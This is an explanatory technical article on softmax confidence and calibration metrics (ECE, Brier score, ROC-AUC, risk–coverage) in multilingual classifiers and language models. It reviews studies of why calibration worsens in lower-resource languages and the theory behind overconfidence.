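# Softmax confidence in multilingual text classifiers and why it degrades in lower-resource languages

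## What is softmax confidence, and how is it judged?

A text classifier gives each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive, neutral or negative for a product review. Most neural network classifiers also give every label a probability. The largest of these is the classifier's softmax confidence, named after the softmax function that produces the probabilities. It is also called maximum softmax probability or softmax response. Applications use it to decide when to act on a label without human review. For example, a support desk might route a message automatically if the confidence is at least 0.9 and pass it to a person otherwise.

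Many classifiers use a single model for dozens of languages. Accuracy usually drops in languages with little text or few labelled examples. This would be manageable if confidence fell with accuracy and the wrong answers received the low scores. Whether this happens depends on the language, the model and what the score is used for, because confidence can be unreliable in several separate ways.

### From a sentence to a probability

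A classifier with three labels might be given the Swahili review "Huduma ilikuwa nzuri sana" ("The service was very good"). A tokeniser first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "sana" may stay whole, while "ilikuwa" may be split into two or three pieces. Each token is then converted into a list of numbers. An encoder, which is a stack of neural-network layers, recomputes these lists at each layer so that each token's numbers depend on all the other tokens. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, a widely used encoder with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. Its base version has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, and its large version has 24 layers and uses 1,024.

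The tokeniser also puts a special marker at the start of the text, and the marker's vector after the last layer represents the whole sentence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces this design to the English encoder BERT and cites research showing that it discards useful information held in other tokens and in earlier layers. A small classification layer multiplies the marker's vector by a set of weights for each label, which gives each label a raw score called a logit. Suppose the logits for the Swahili review are 4 for positive, 1 for neutral and 0 for negative.

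Logits can take any value, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of label i and n is the number of labels. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier therefore returns "positive" with a confidence of about 0.94.

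Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so 104, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities. The outputs have the form of probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, but the formula doesn't take into account how often the classifier is right. Only a test on labelled text can show whether answers given 0.94 confidence are right 94% of the time.

Some recent evidence comes from larger systems. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examine what they call decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question. Applications compare these probabilities with a threshold, as they do with a classifier's confidence, so the same measures apply.

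### Multilingual encoders and lower-resource languages

Developers train an encoder in two stages. During pretraining, they hide some of the tokens in a large amount of unlabelled text and train the model to predict them. During fine-tuning, they add the classification layer and train the whole model on labelled examples of the task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) established this method and showed that one additional output layer was enough for a wide range of tasks. A multilingual encoder is pretrained the same way, but on text in many languages at once. Two such encoders recur in this field's research. They are mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 102 languages, and XLM-R, trained on web text in 100.

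Labelled examples are expensive and most are in English, so developers often fine-tune a multilingual encoder on English examples alone and then use it in other languages. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of XLM-R on English sentence pairs from XNLI, a benchmark in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model labelled 89.1% of English pairs correctly, 84.1% of French pairs and 73.9% of Swahili pairs. mBERT's accuracy fell much further, from 82.1% in English to 50.4% in Swahili. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

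"Lower-resource" can refer to either stage. It may mean that the encoder was pretrained on little text in the language, or that few labelled examples of the task exist. XLM-R's pretraining corpus, for example, holds 300.8 GiB of English but only 0.4 GiB of Somali and 0.3 GiB of Hausa. The two kinds of scarcity often occur together, but French, with 56.8 GiB of pretraining text, contributed no labelled examples in the XNLI experiment above.

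Studies differ in which kind of data is scarce, and this affects how widely their results apply. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, define resource level by the amount of pretraining text, and the lowest-resource language they tested was Swahili. The encoders cover many languages with less pretraining text than Swahili, so the results may understate the problem in those languages. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions*, also made labelled data scarce in English, training some classifiers on as few as 100 sentences. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, fine-tuned one of their classifiers, an XLM-R model, on labelled data in all 51 languages of MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests, so the differences between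 languages there come mostly from pretraining.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the inputs that receive confidence p should be labelled correctly.

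The crudest check compares two averages. Du and colleagues define overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive figure means that the scores are too high overall. This can hide a good deal, since scores that are too high in one range may cancel scores that are too low in another. Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids most of the cancelling. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

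ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives a toy example with nine answers. Six are right, with confidences of 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85, and three are wrong, with confidences of 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92. With five bins of equal width, the lowest two are empty and the other three are as follows.

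| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.104, or 10.4 points. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by only 4.9 points, because the underconfident middle bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two.

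The Brier score does not use bins. For each input, it takes the probability of every label, subtracts 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not, squares the differences and averages them. In the form that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes as modern usage, the score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The Swahili review above would score 0.002 if "positive" is the correct label and 0.60 if "neutral" is. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A two-label classifier that is right 90% of the time and always gives 0.9 scores 0.09, while one that is right 70% of the time and always gives 0.7 scores 0.21, although both are perfectly calibrated. So a higher Brier score in a lower-resource language does not by itself show that confidence is less well calibrated there.

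### Error ranking and thresholds

For many purposes, how confidence ranks answers matters more than its exact value. If wrong answers reliably score below right ones, a person can review just the lowest-scoring answers. The usual measure of this ranking is ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Pavlovic's nine answers form 18 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right one scores higher in 11 of them, so ROC-AUC is 0.61. The wrong answer with a confidence of 0.92 accounts for most of the other seven pairs.

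*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that softmax confidence can help distinguish correct predictions from errors even when it is misleading as a probability. Its sentiment classifier for film reviews got 11.9% of test reviews wrong, with an average confidence of 74% on those errors. Confidence still separated correct predictions from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. The paper proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for other scores to beat. Alternatives include Monte Carlo dropout, which combines several runs with random units switched off, and scores based on an input's distance from the training data.

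Selective prediction means acting only on answers whose confidence clears a threshold and deferring the rest. The handled share is the proportion of inputs that clear the threshold, and the selective error is the error rate among them. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the toy case handles three of its nine inputs and gets one of the three wrong. Many papers call the handled share "coverage", but in conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate labels for each input, coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label.

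Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective error against handled share. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), a study of Indonesian regional languages, summarises ranking with the area under this curve (AURC), where lower is better. It notes that a model can be well calibrated on average and still rank its errors poorly. For the nine answers, averaging the selective error over the nine possible handled shares gives an AURC of 0.37. Perfect ordering would give 0.08 rather than zero, because the three wrong answers are eventually included. AURC thus depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a less accurate language will tend to have a worse AURC even if its answers are ranked equally well. ROC-AUC does not have this built-in penalty.

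Neither selective error nor ranking shows how much good work goes to waste. Yao and colleagues derive the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly but defers anyway:

correct but deferred = accuracy − handled share × (1 − selective error)

In the toy case this is 6/9 − 3/9 × 2/3, or four answers in nine. In a real case, Yao and colleagues sent the same request for the time, in several languages, to an OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna. The model picked the right intent in English, Swahili and Javanese, with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. At a threshold of 0.9, only the English speaker would get an automatic answer.

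### Three different failures

A hypothetical example distinguishes the main ways confidence can fail. Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages in languages A, B and C into ten topics, and labels 700 out of 1,000 messages correctly in each language. The languages differ only in the confidence scores and how those scores relate to the errors.

In language A, confidence averages 85%, so the classifier is overconfident by 15 points. It is right on 94 of the 100 answers it scores at 0.97, 516 of the 600 at 0.93, and 90 of the 300 at 0.65. Accuracy rises with the score, but every score is too high. A threshold of 0.9 lets 700 messages through, and 13% of those are wrong, compared with the roughly 6% implied by the scores.

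In language B, average confidence matches accuracy at 70%, but right and wrong answers both get scores very close to 0.70. A threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects every answer, while 0.6 accepts them all, including the 30% that are wrong. No threshold in between filters out errors better than chance.

In language C, the answers fall into the same three groups as in A, with the same number right in each, but the scores are 0.94, 0.86 and 0.30. Each score equals its group's accuracy, and the ranking is as good as in A. At a threshold of 0.9, however, the classifier handles only 100 messages, and 606 of its 700 correct answers go to a person.

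| Invented figures | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 15 points | about 0 | 0 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Handled share at 0.9 | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Selective error at 0.9 | 13% | none handled | 6% |
| Brier score of the confidence | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The three languages also need different remedies. Recalibration aims to lower A's scores until they match its accuracy, commonly by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. If it succeeded completely, A would match C, with its selective error falling from 13% to 6% and its handled share from 70% to 10%. Correcting overconfidence can therefore create a backlog for human reviewers. C's scores need no correction. Lowering its threshold to 0.85 would raise the handled share to 70% but also raise the selective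 error to 13%, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Yao and colleagues make the related point that, in real systems, calibration may require lower confidence in a language where the classifier is less accurate. B is harder to fix because neither a new threshold nor any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores can separate its errors from its correct answers.

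The Brier row applies the score to the confidence alone, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score reflects both kinds of quality. In a standard decomposition that Lane sets out, it equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared mismatch between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. It is 0.04 for A and zero for B and C. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group of answers departs from the overall accuracy, and is 0.07 for A and C and zero for B. Uncertainty depends only on the 70% accuracy, so it is 0.21 for all three. Language B has the worst Brier score of the three even though its ECE is almost perfect.

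### Where ECE misleads

ECE is still the most common measure in multilingual work, and language B shows its best-known weakness. A classifier that always reports its own average accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect ECE of zero. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that labels every picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.7, in a dataset where 70% of the pictures show cats. The model's confidence is useless for finding its errors because it is the same for every picture.

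ECE also depends on the bins. Sorting the same nine answers from the toy case into ten bins instead of five (with the answer at exactly 0.70 in the lower of its two possible bins) raises the result from 0.104 to 0.176. The effect is smaller with large test sets, and Jiang and colleagues saw little variation between 10 and 100 bins. But Yao and colleagues use 10 bins, Du and colleagues 15, and Jiang and colleagues 100, which is one reason to compare languages within a study before comparing figures across studies. Binning can also miss errors, because opposite errors inside one bin cancel. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method, with or without bins, can reliably estimate the true calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about the classifier.

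How researchers combine tasks can affect ECE as much as the choice of bins. Du and colleagues report an ECE of 7.2% in English when they compute it separately for 17 kinds of task and average the results, but only about 4.1% per language when they pool all of a language's test items first. The two figures are based on somewhat different items, but pooling also lets overconfidence on one task offset underconfidence on another, which doesn't help a user who has only one of those tasks.

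Test-set size may be the most troublesome influence on comparisons between languages. Lane points out that measured ECE falls as the number of test items grows, even when the quality of the confidence stays fixed. This happens because chance moves each bin's measured accuracy away from its true value, especially in small samples, and ECE counts every deviation as an error. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 would have an average ECE of nearly 4 points on 100 test items and just over 1 point on 1,000. Lower-resource languages often have smaller test sets, so part of an apparent rise in calibration error can come from test-set size unless the study uses the same number of items in each language.

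## How much does calibration error rise in lower-resource languages?

Classifiers fine-tuned on English usually have a higher ECE in other languages. In the first systematic study, the average rise ranged from almost nothing to 7 points, depending on the task and encoder, and the rise in Swahili reached almost 15 points. Results for large language models are less consistent, and some are underconfident outside English rather than overconfident. A few recent studies find no rise in average ECE.

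The size of the rise in calibration error also depends on what else changes between training and testing. If the task or subject changes along with the language, part of the rise may not be due to the language.

### Encoders fine-tuned in English

Ahuja and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and the large version of XLM-R on English examples of four tasks, then computed ECE on each language's test data. One task was XNLI, the sentence-pair test from the previous section. In XCOPA, the classifier sees a statement and two alternatives and picks the one that is the statement's cause or effect. In MARC, it predicts an Amazon review's star rating, from one to five. In PAWS-X, it decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the pairs are designed to make paraphrases and non-paraphrases hard to tell apart.

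| Task | Encoder | ECE in English (%) | Average ECE in other languages (%) | Highest ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | XLM-R | 7.32 | 13.34 | 19.07 (Swahili) |
| XNLI | mBERT | 5.44 | 12.34 | 45.15 (Thai) |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 14.54 | 20.07 | 29.33 (Swahili) |
| XCOPA | mBERT | 23.40 | 23.51 | 29.02 (Swahili) |
| MARC | XLM-R | 7.15 | 9.65 | 13.45 (Chinese) |
| MARC | mBERT | 9.38 | 11.11 | 17.33 (Japanese) |
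| PAWS-X | XLM-R | 1.93 | 4.28 | 5.88 (Japanese) |
| PAWS-X | mBERT | 3.57 | 10.32 | 15.65 (Korean) |

On XNLI, XLM-R's average ECE is nearly twice as high in other languages as in English, and its ECE in Swahili is 2.6 times the English figure. XLM-R labels 74.9% of the non-English pairs correctly with an average ECE of 13.3 points, so its mean confidence on them could be as high as 88%. Test-set size is unlikely to explain the gap, because each task has the same number of test items in every language.

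Three of the four tasks, XNLI, XCOPA and PAWS-X, use human translations of English test items with the same labels, so little changes except the language. In MARC, customers wrote the reviews in each language, and the products and rating habits may vary too. Even so, calibration error rises fairly little on MARC, by an average of 2.5 points for XLM-R and 1.7 for mBERT.

The clear exception to the pattern is mBERT on XCOPA, where ECE is as bad in English as in other languages. Its English ECE is already above 23 points, so the lack of an increase doesn't show that its confidence transfers well. Its accuracy outside English averages only 54.5%, when guessing between the two alternatives would give 50%.

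A single language can also have a large effect on an average. mBERT's ECE in Thai is 45 points, more than eight times its English figure. Its average ECE over the 14 non-English languages in XNLI is 12.3 points with Thai and about 9.8 without it, which is still well above English.

Distance from English plausibly explains part of the rise in ECE, so these figures cannot be attributed to a lack of data alone. MARC and PAWS-X contain only high-resource languages, yet ECE also rises on them, most of all in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Ahuja and colleagues found that XLM-R's ECE tended to be higher for languages with less pretraining text and for languages less similar to English.

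The study acknowledges that it leaves out languages with fewer resources than Swahili. XCOPA includes Quechua and Haitian Creole, but the study excludes both because neither encoder was pretrained on them.

Ahuja and colleagues used only 40,000 of XNLI's 392,000 English training examples for their main results, to save computing time. Using all of them in a preliminary run improved calibration, but ECE was still higher for other languages than for English, especially for Swahili, Thai and Urdu.

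### The effect of training data, model size and task

Jiang and colleagues presented a broader comparison at the same 2022 conference. They fine-tuned mBERT and both sizes of XLM-R on English and tested them in German, French, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. All seven languages have more pretraining text than Swahili, so the results mainly reflect distance from English. When fine-tuned on the full XNLI training set, the large XLM-R had an ECE of 6.6 points in English, 9.6 in Spanish and 14.7 in Hindi.

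The table shows their XNLI results averaged over the seven target languages, for the full English training set and for subsets of 1,000 and 100 examples.

| Encoder | Training examples | ECE in English (%) | Average ECE in the seven other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | full set | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| XLM-R large | 1,000 | 22.0 | 29.1 |
| XLM-R large | 100 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| XLM-R base | full set | 10.8 | 18.5 |
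| XLM-R base | 1,000 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| XLM-R base | 100 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| mBERT | full set | 10.9 | 20.9 |
| mBERT | 1,000 | 26.4 | 27.3 |
| mBERT | 100 | 45.9 | 45.2 |

Here, reducing the number of labeled examples raises ECE much more than changing the language. Going from the full training set to 1,000 examples adds 15 points to the large XLM-R's ECE in English, whereas going from English to Hindi with the full set adds 8. At 100 examples, calibration is so poor in every language that the gap between English and the others disappears. The large XLM-R then classifies only 41% of English pairs correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. As with mBERT on XCOPA, equal ECE across languages can mean that the model does equally badly in all of them.

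Jiang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders are usually better calibrated, and that their calibration error grows more slowly as the target language gets further from English. The XNLI results support this for the two sizes of XLM-R, but the results for part-of-speech tagging, in which the model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, do not. With the full training set, the base version's calibration error on tagging averages 9.0 points outside English, and the large version's averages 10.5. The base version is also slightly better calibrated on dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words.

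A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. The clearest example is a pair of large XLM-R classifiers whose confidence was corrected by temperature scaling on English data. The one trained on 100 XNLI examples had an ECE of 2.8 points in English and 3.8 in Hindi, while the one trained on the full set had 4.5 and 5.6. Yet the first was right on about 40% of pairs in each language, and the second on 88% in English and 76% in Hindi.

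The rise in calibration error also depends on the task. The other tasks that cover all seven languages are part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and named-entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. In tagging, the large XLM-R's ECE rises from 3.2 points in English to 13.4 in Hindi and 18.6 in Chinese, a steeper rise than on XNLI. In named-entity recognition, its ECE rises from 5.0 in English to 17.0 in Arabic, but is slightly lower in German, at 4.2, than in English.

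The largest errors occur in two event-extraction tasks, ACE and BETTER, which were tested only in English and Arabic. In both, the model first finds the words that refer to an event or its participants, then assigns them a type. On ACE, XLM-R's ECE for finding the words rises from 36.8 points in English to 67.4 in Arabic, while its ECE for assigning the type rises from 11.3 to 13.8. Most of the overall rise therefore comes from finding the words, which is the harder step.

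The labels stay the same in all six tasks, but some of these comparisons change more than the language. The Arabic event-extraction documents are not translations of the English ones, so they can also differ in subject and style. For tagging and parsing, Jiang and colleagues chose a test collection with parallel sentences in every language to avoid differences in domain.

### Large language models

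A large language model can classify text without an added classification layer. The user poses a multiple-choice question, and the model's softmax probabilities for the option letters serve as its confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured confidence this way in eight model families and over 100 languages. Most of the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

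The study used two human-translated tests, so the task and labels stay the same while the language changes. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and the authors sampled 1,000 questions per language. Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. Each prompt contained eight worked examples in the language of the question, so this is not zero-shot transfer from English labels, and any advantage for English has to come from the model's earlier training.

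On MMMLU, the ECE of LLaMA3 (the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B) was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 across the other languages. The next table breaks down the results for the six models with published figures for each language. The lower-resource group follows the source paper's division: Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. The high-resource column excludes English, which would lower its average.

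| Model | ECE in English (%) | ECE in other high-resource languages (%) | ECE in lower-resource languages (%) | Accuracy in lower-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.8 | 23.0 | 36.3 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.0 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 16.8 | 27.1 | 35.1 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 18.4 | 36.6 | 18.1 |

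Five of the six models have a higher ECE in the lower-resource group than in the other high-resource languages. LLaMA3 is the exception because its error is large almost everywhere outside English. The figures for Mistral and DeepSeek are hard to interpret because their accuracy in the lower-resource group is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration measures in languages where accuracy is at or below chance.

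Of the remaining two models, Qwen3 had an ECE of 12.1 points in English and 13.7 in the other languages. The authors link this small difference to its pretraining on 119 languages. Olmo3 was slightly worse calibrated in English, at 28.7 points against 27.2 in the other languages.

LLaMA3 and Aya are also miscalibrated in opposite directions. Aya, a model designed for many languages, is overconfident in all of them, including English. Its confidence on MMMLU averages 76.9%, but fewer than half of its answers are correct. LLaMA3 is well calibrated only in English and tends to be underconfident in other languages. In Japanese, for example, it answers 43% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 24%. An application with a high confidence threshold would send most of those correct answers to a person.

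The exact MMMLU figures may be unreliable, because some do not fit the usual formula for ECE. In Chinese, LLaMA3's mean confidence was 23.2% and its accuracy was 23.1%. Its average confidence was also similar for right answers (22.2%) and wrong answers (23.6%). The usual formula weights each bin by the number of answers in it, and under that weighting these averages rule out the published ECE of 41.9 points. A formula that weighted all bins equally, even nearly empty ones, could produce such a value.

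LLaMA3 still does better in English on the cruder comparison of average confidence with accuracy, but the contrast is much weaker. Its average confidence is 2.5 points below its accuracy in English and, on average, 6.7 points below in the other languages.

The average gap is below one point in Bengali and Swahili and two points in Yoruba, but LLaMA3's confidence is of little use in these languages because right answers score only 2 to 4 points higher than wrong ones, compared with 24 points in English. ROC-AUC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, differs between English and the other languages more consistently across models than ECE does. It is lower outside English in all eight models, by 0.06 to 0.16. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the test questions to estimate uncertainty, the ranges for English and the other languages did not overlap in seven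 models for ROC-AUC and in five for ECE.

On Belebele, which covers many more lower-resource languages, ECE varies irregularly with a language's resources. LLaMA3's ECE is 4.0 points in English and averages 10.9 across all the varieties. ECE is only 2.1 points in Lao and 2.4 in Oromo, where accuracy is about 32% and guessing would give 25%. In Japanese, ECE is around 30 points, though accuracy is 67%. In Burmese and Georgian, accuracy is below 2% and ECE is around 70 points.

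Zhou and colleagues find that languages with a larger share of web pages, which they use as a stand-in for pretraining text, tend to have better (lower) Brier scores (rank correlation −0.59) and higher ROC-AUC (rank correlation 0.66). The ROC-AUC result is more informative because Brier scores also reflect accuracy. It suggests that confidence is worse at ranking errors below correct predictions in languages with less text.

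The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was calibrated about as poorly as the 8-billion-parameter version on the multiple-choice benchmark MMMLU, with an average ECE of 23.5 points. ECE was also high when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers to factual questions, averaging 17.6 points in English and 35.4 in six other languages across four ways of measuring confidence.

### What instruction tuning adds

After pretraining, developers usually put a language model through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with suitable responses. Most of this data is in high-resource languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction tuning also affects confidence in languages missing from the tuning data.

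One study tuned the base versions of Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on one of three instruction datasets (Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture). It measured calibration on two sets of exam questions, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29, each with the same questions in every language. Each candidate answer was scored by how likely it was under the model, and the scores were converted into probabilities.

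Most of these tests change both the task and the language, because the models are trained on general requests and tested on exam questions. The English results help separate the two effects, since any loss of calibration in English cannot come from an unfamiliar language.

Tuning barely changed Llama's average accuracy on GlobalMMLU, which was 43.1% before and about 44% after. But its average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.3 points to 7.1 after tuning on OpenHermes, 7.3 on Tulu3Mixture and 16.2 on Alpaca.

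| Language | Llama's ECE before tuning (%) | ECE after Alpaca (%) | ECE after OpenHermes (%) | ECE after Tulu3Mixture (%) | Accuracy before and after Tulu3Mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 60.3 → 60.9 |
| French | 2.2 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 52.5 → 54.1 |
| Arabic | 2.5 | 19.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 45.3 → 45.7 |
| Bengali | 2.7 | 19.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 37.5 → 38.3 |
| Amharic | 5.5 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 29.2 → 30.5 |

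Before tuning, Llama is nearly as well calibrated in Bengali as in English, despite a 23-point difference in accuracy. Tuning raises ECE in English too, and much of the increase is therefore not specific to lower-resource languages. Tuning on Alpaca raises ECE more in Arabic and Bengali than in English, but tuning on Tulu3Mixture raises it less in those two languages than in English and slightly lowers it in Amharic.

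The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that confidence can rise in languages missing from the tuning data without a matching gain in accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' Yoruba example, tuning on OpenHermes or Tulu3Mixture made the models more confident but no more accurate. Similarly, after Gemma was tuned on OpenHermes, its ECE in Bengali rose from 6.9 to 37.3 points, while its accuracy rose by only 3 points. In English, its ECE rose almost as much, from 3.2 to 31.1 points, but its accuracy rose by 7 points.

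Instruction tuning had mixed effects on calibration on MMLU-ProX, which offers up to ten options per question. Tuning on Tulu3Mixture raised Mistral's average accuracy from 23.8% to 31.2% and lowered its ECE from 15.0 to 12.9 points. The same data raised Llama's accuracy by over 10 points, but also raised its ECE by 2 points. Instruction tuning therefore does not always make confidence less reliable, and the choice of tuning data and test can matter as much as the language.

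The possible difference in ECE formula may partly explain why the two studies disagree about closely related models. In Arabic, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 33.1 points for the developer's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was underconfident. Huang and colleagues tuned the same base model themselves and report between 6.6 and 19.4 points. The studies also differed in their tuning data, prompts and ways of scoring the options.

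The scoring method alone can change the measured calibration error considerably. Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on LLaMA3, using a smaller sample of questions for two of them. With option letters, ECE averaged 23.1 points outside English and was 4.6 in English. With the probability of each option's full text, the figures were 27.0 and 20.1, and when the model generated its answer, they were 12.2 and 6.7. English had the lower error with all three methods, by 5.5 to 18.5 points.

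## Why can a classifier stay confident about text it reads poorly?

Softmax confidence depends on where the encoder places a text relative to the boundaries between labels. The calculation does not measure whether the text resembles the training data. If an encoder places Swahili reviews somewhat differently from English ones, the classifier can get more of them wrong without becoming less confident. A different shift can instead lower its confidence in correct answers.

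Parts of this explanation are mathematically certain, and experiments, mostly on images, support others. Its application to multilingual encoders is still partly conjecture.

### Logits and the decision boundary

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers, or features, in the vector that represents the text, plus a constant:

logit of label i = wᵢ · z + bᵢ

Here z is the text's vector, wᵢ holds the label's weights and bᵢ is its constant. With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits:

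confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|gap|))

A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The vectors with a gap of 0 form the decision boundary, and the gap grows in proportion to a vector's distance from it.

A toy classifier with two features has weights of 1.5 and 0 for "positive" and −1.5 and 0 for "negative", with no constants, so the gap between the two scores is three times the first feature. If the second feature lies between −1 and 1 in every English review, a text with features 1 and 50 is unlike any of them. It still gets a confidence of 0.95, the same as an English review with features 1 and 0. Real classifiers use hundreds of features and rarely have weights of exactly zero, but a vector can always move parallel to the decision boundary without changing the confidence. This follows from the formula, so it holds for multilingual encoders too.

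According to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021), softmax confidence ranks an unfamiliar input below 95% of the training examples only if the input is closer to a decision boundary than 95% of them are. A score based on the density of the training examples ranks the input that low if it falls outside their clusters.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

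Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99, and it never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights and constants in the classification layer doubles every gap between class scores, which lowers the loss without changing any predicted label.

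Guo and colleagues offered this as an explanation for overconfidence in 2017. In one of their image classifiers, test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while test loss got worse. They also found that strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown causation.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a simpler case, linear classifiers whose training examples a straight boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, makes the weights grow without limit, although only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident in any remaining test errors.

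The same study shows this pattern in a neural network trained on small photographs. Between the 50th and 4,000th passes through the training data, the size of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. Error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

The proof does not cover the usual fine-tuning of a multilingual encoder, which changes every layer and stops long before any limit. Jiang and colleagues allowed up to 256 epochs but stopped early based on results on held-out data. Their results still suggest that the logits grew too large. They fitted the temperature, the number by which temperature scaling divides the logits, on English data for part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and named-entity recognition. A perfectly scaled classifier would need a temperature of 1, but with the full training sets, the best values ranged from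 1.3 to 1.9 for mBERT and XLM-R base.

Oversized logits make a classifier overconfident in English too, so they can't by themselves explain the difference between languages. The encoder must also place texts differently depending on their language.

### Confidence far from the training data

In the best-known theoretical result about unfamiliar inputs, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence as close to 100% as desired (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*). ReLU networks are built from units that replace negative values with zero.

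The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As the input is scaled by a growing multiplier, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the top logit and the others grows linearly with the multiplier, so softmax confidence approaches 1. Confidence still approaches 1 if the logits are divided by a fixed temperature, but the multiplier has to be larger.

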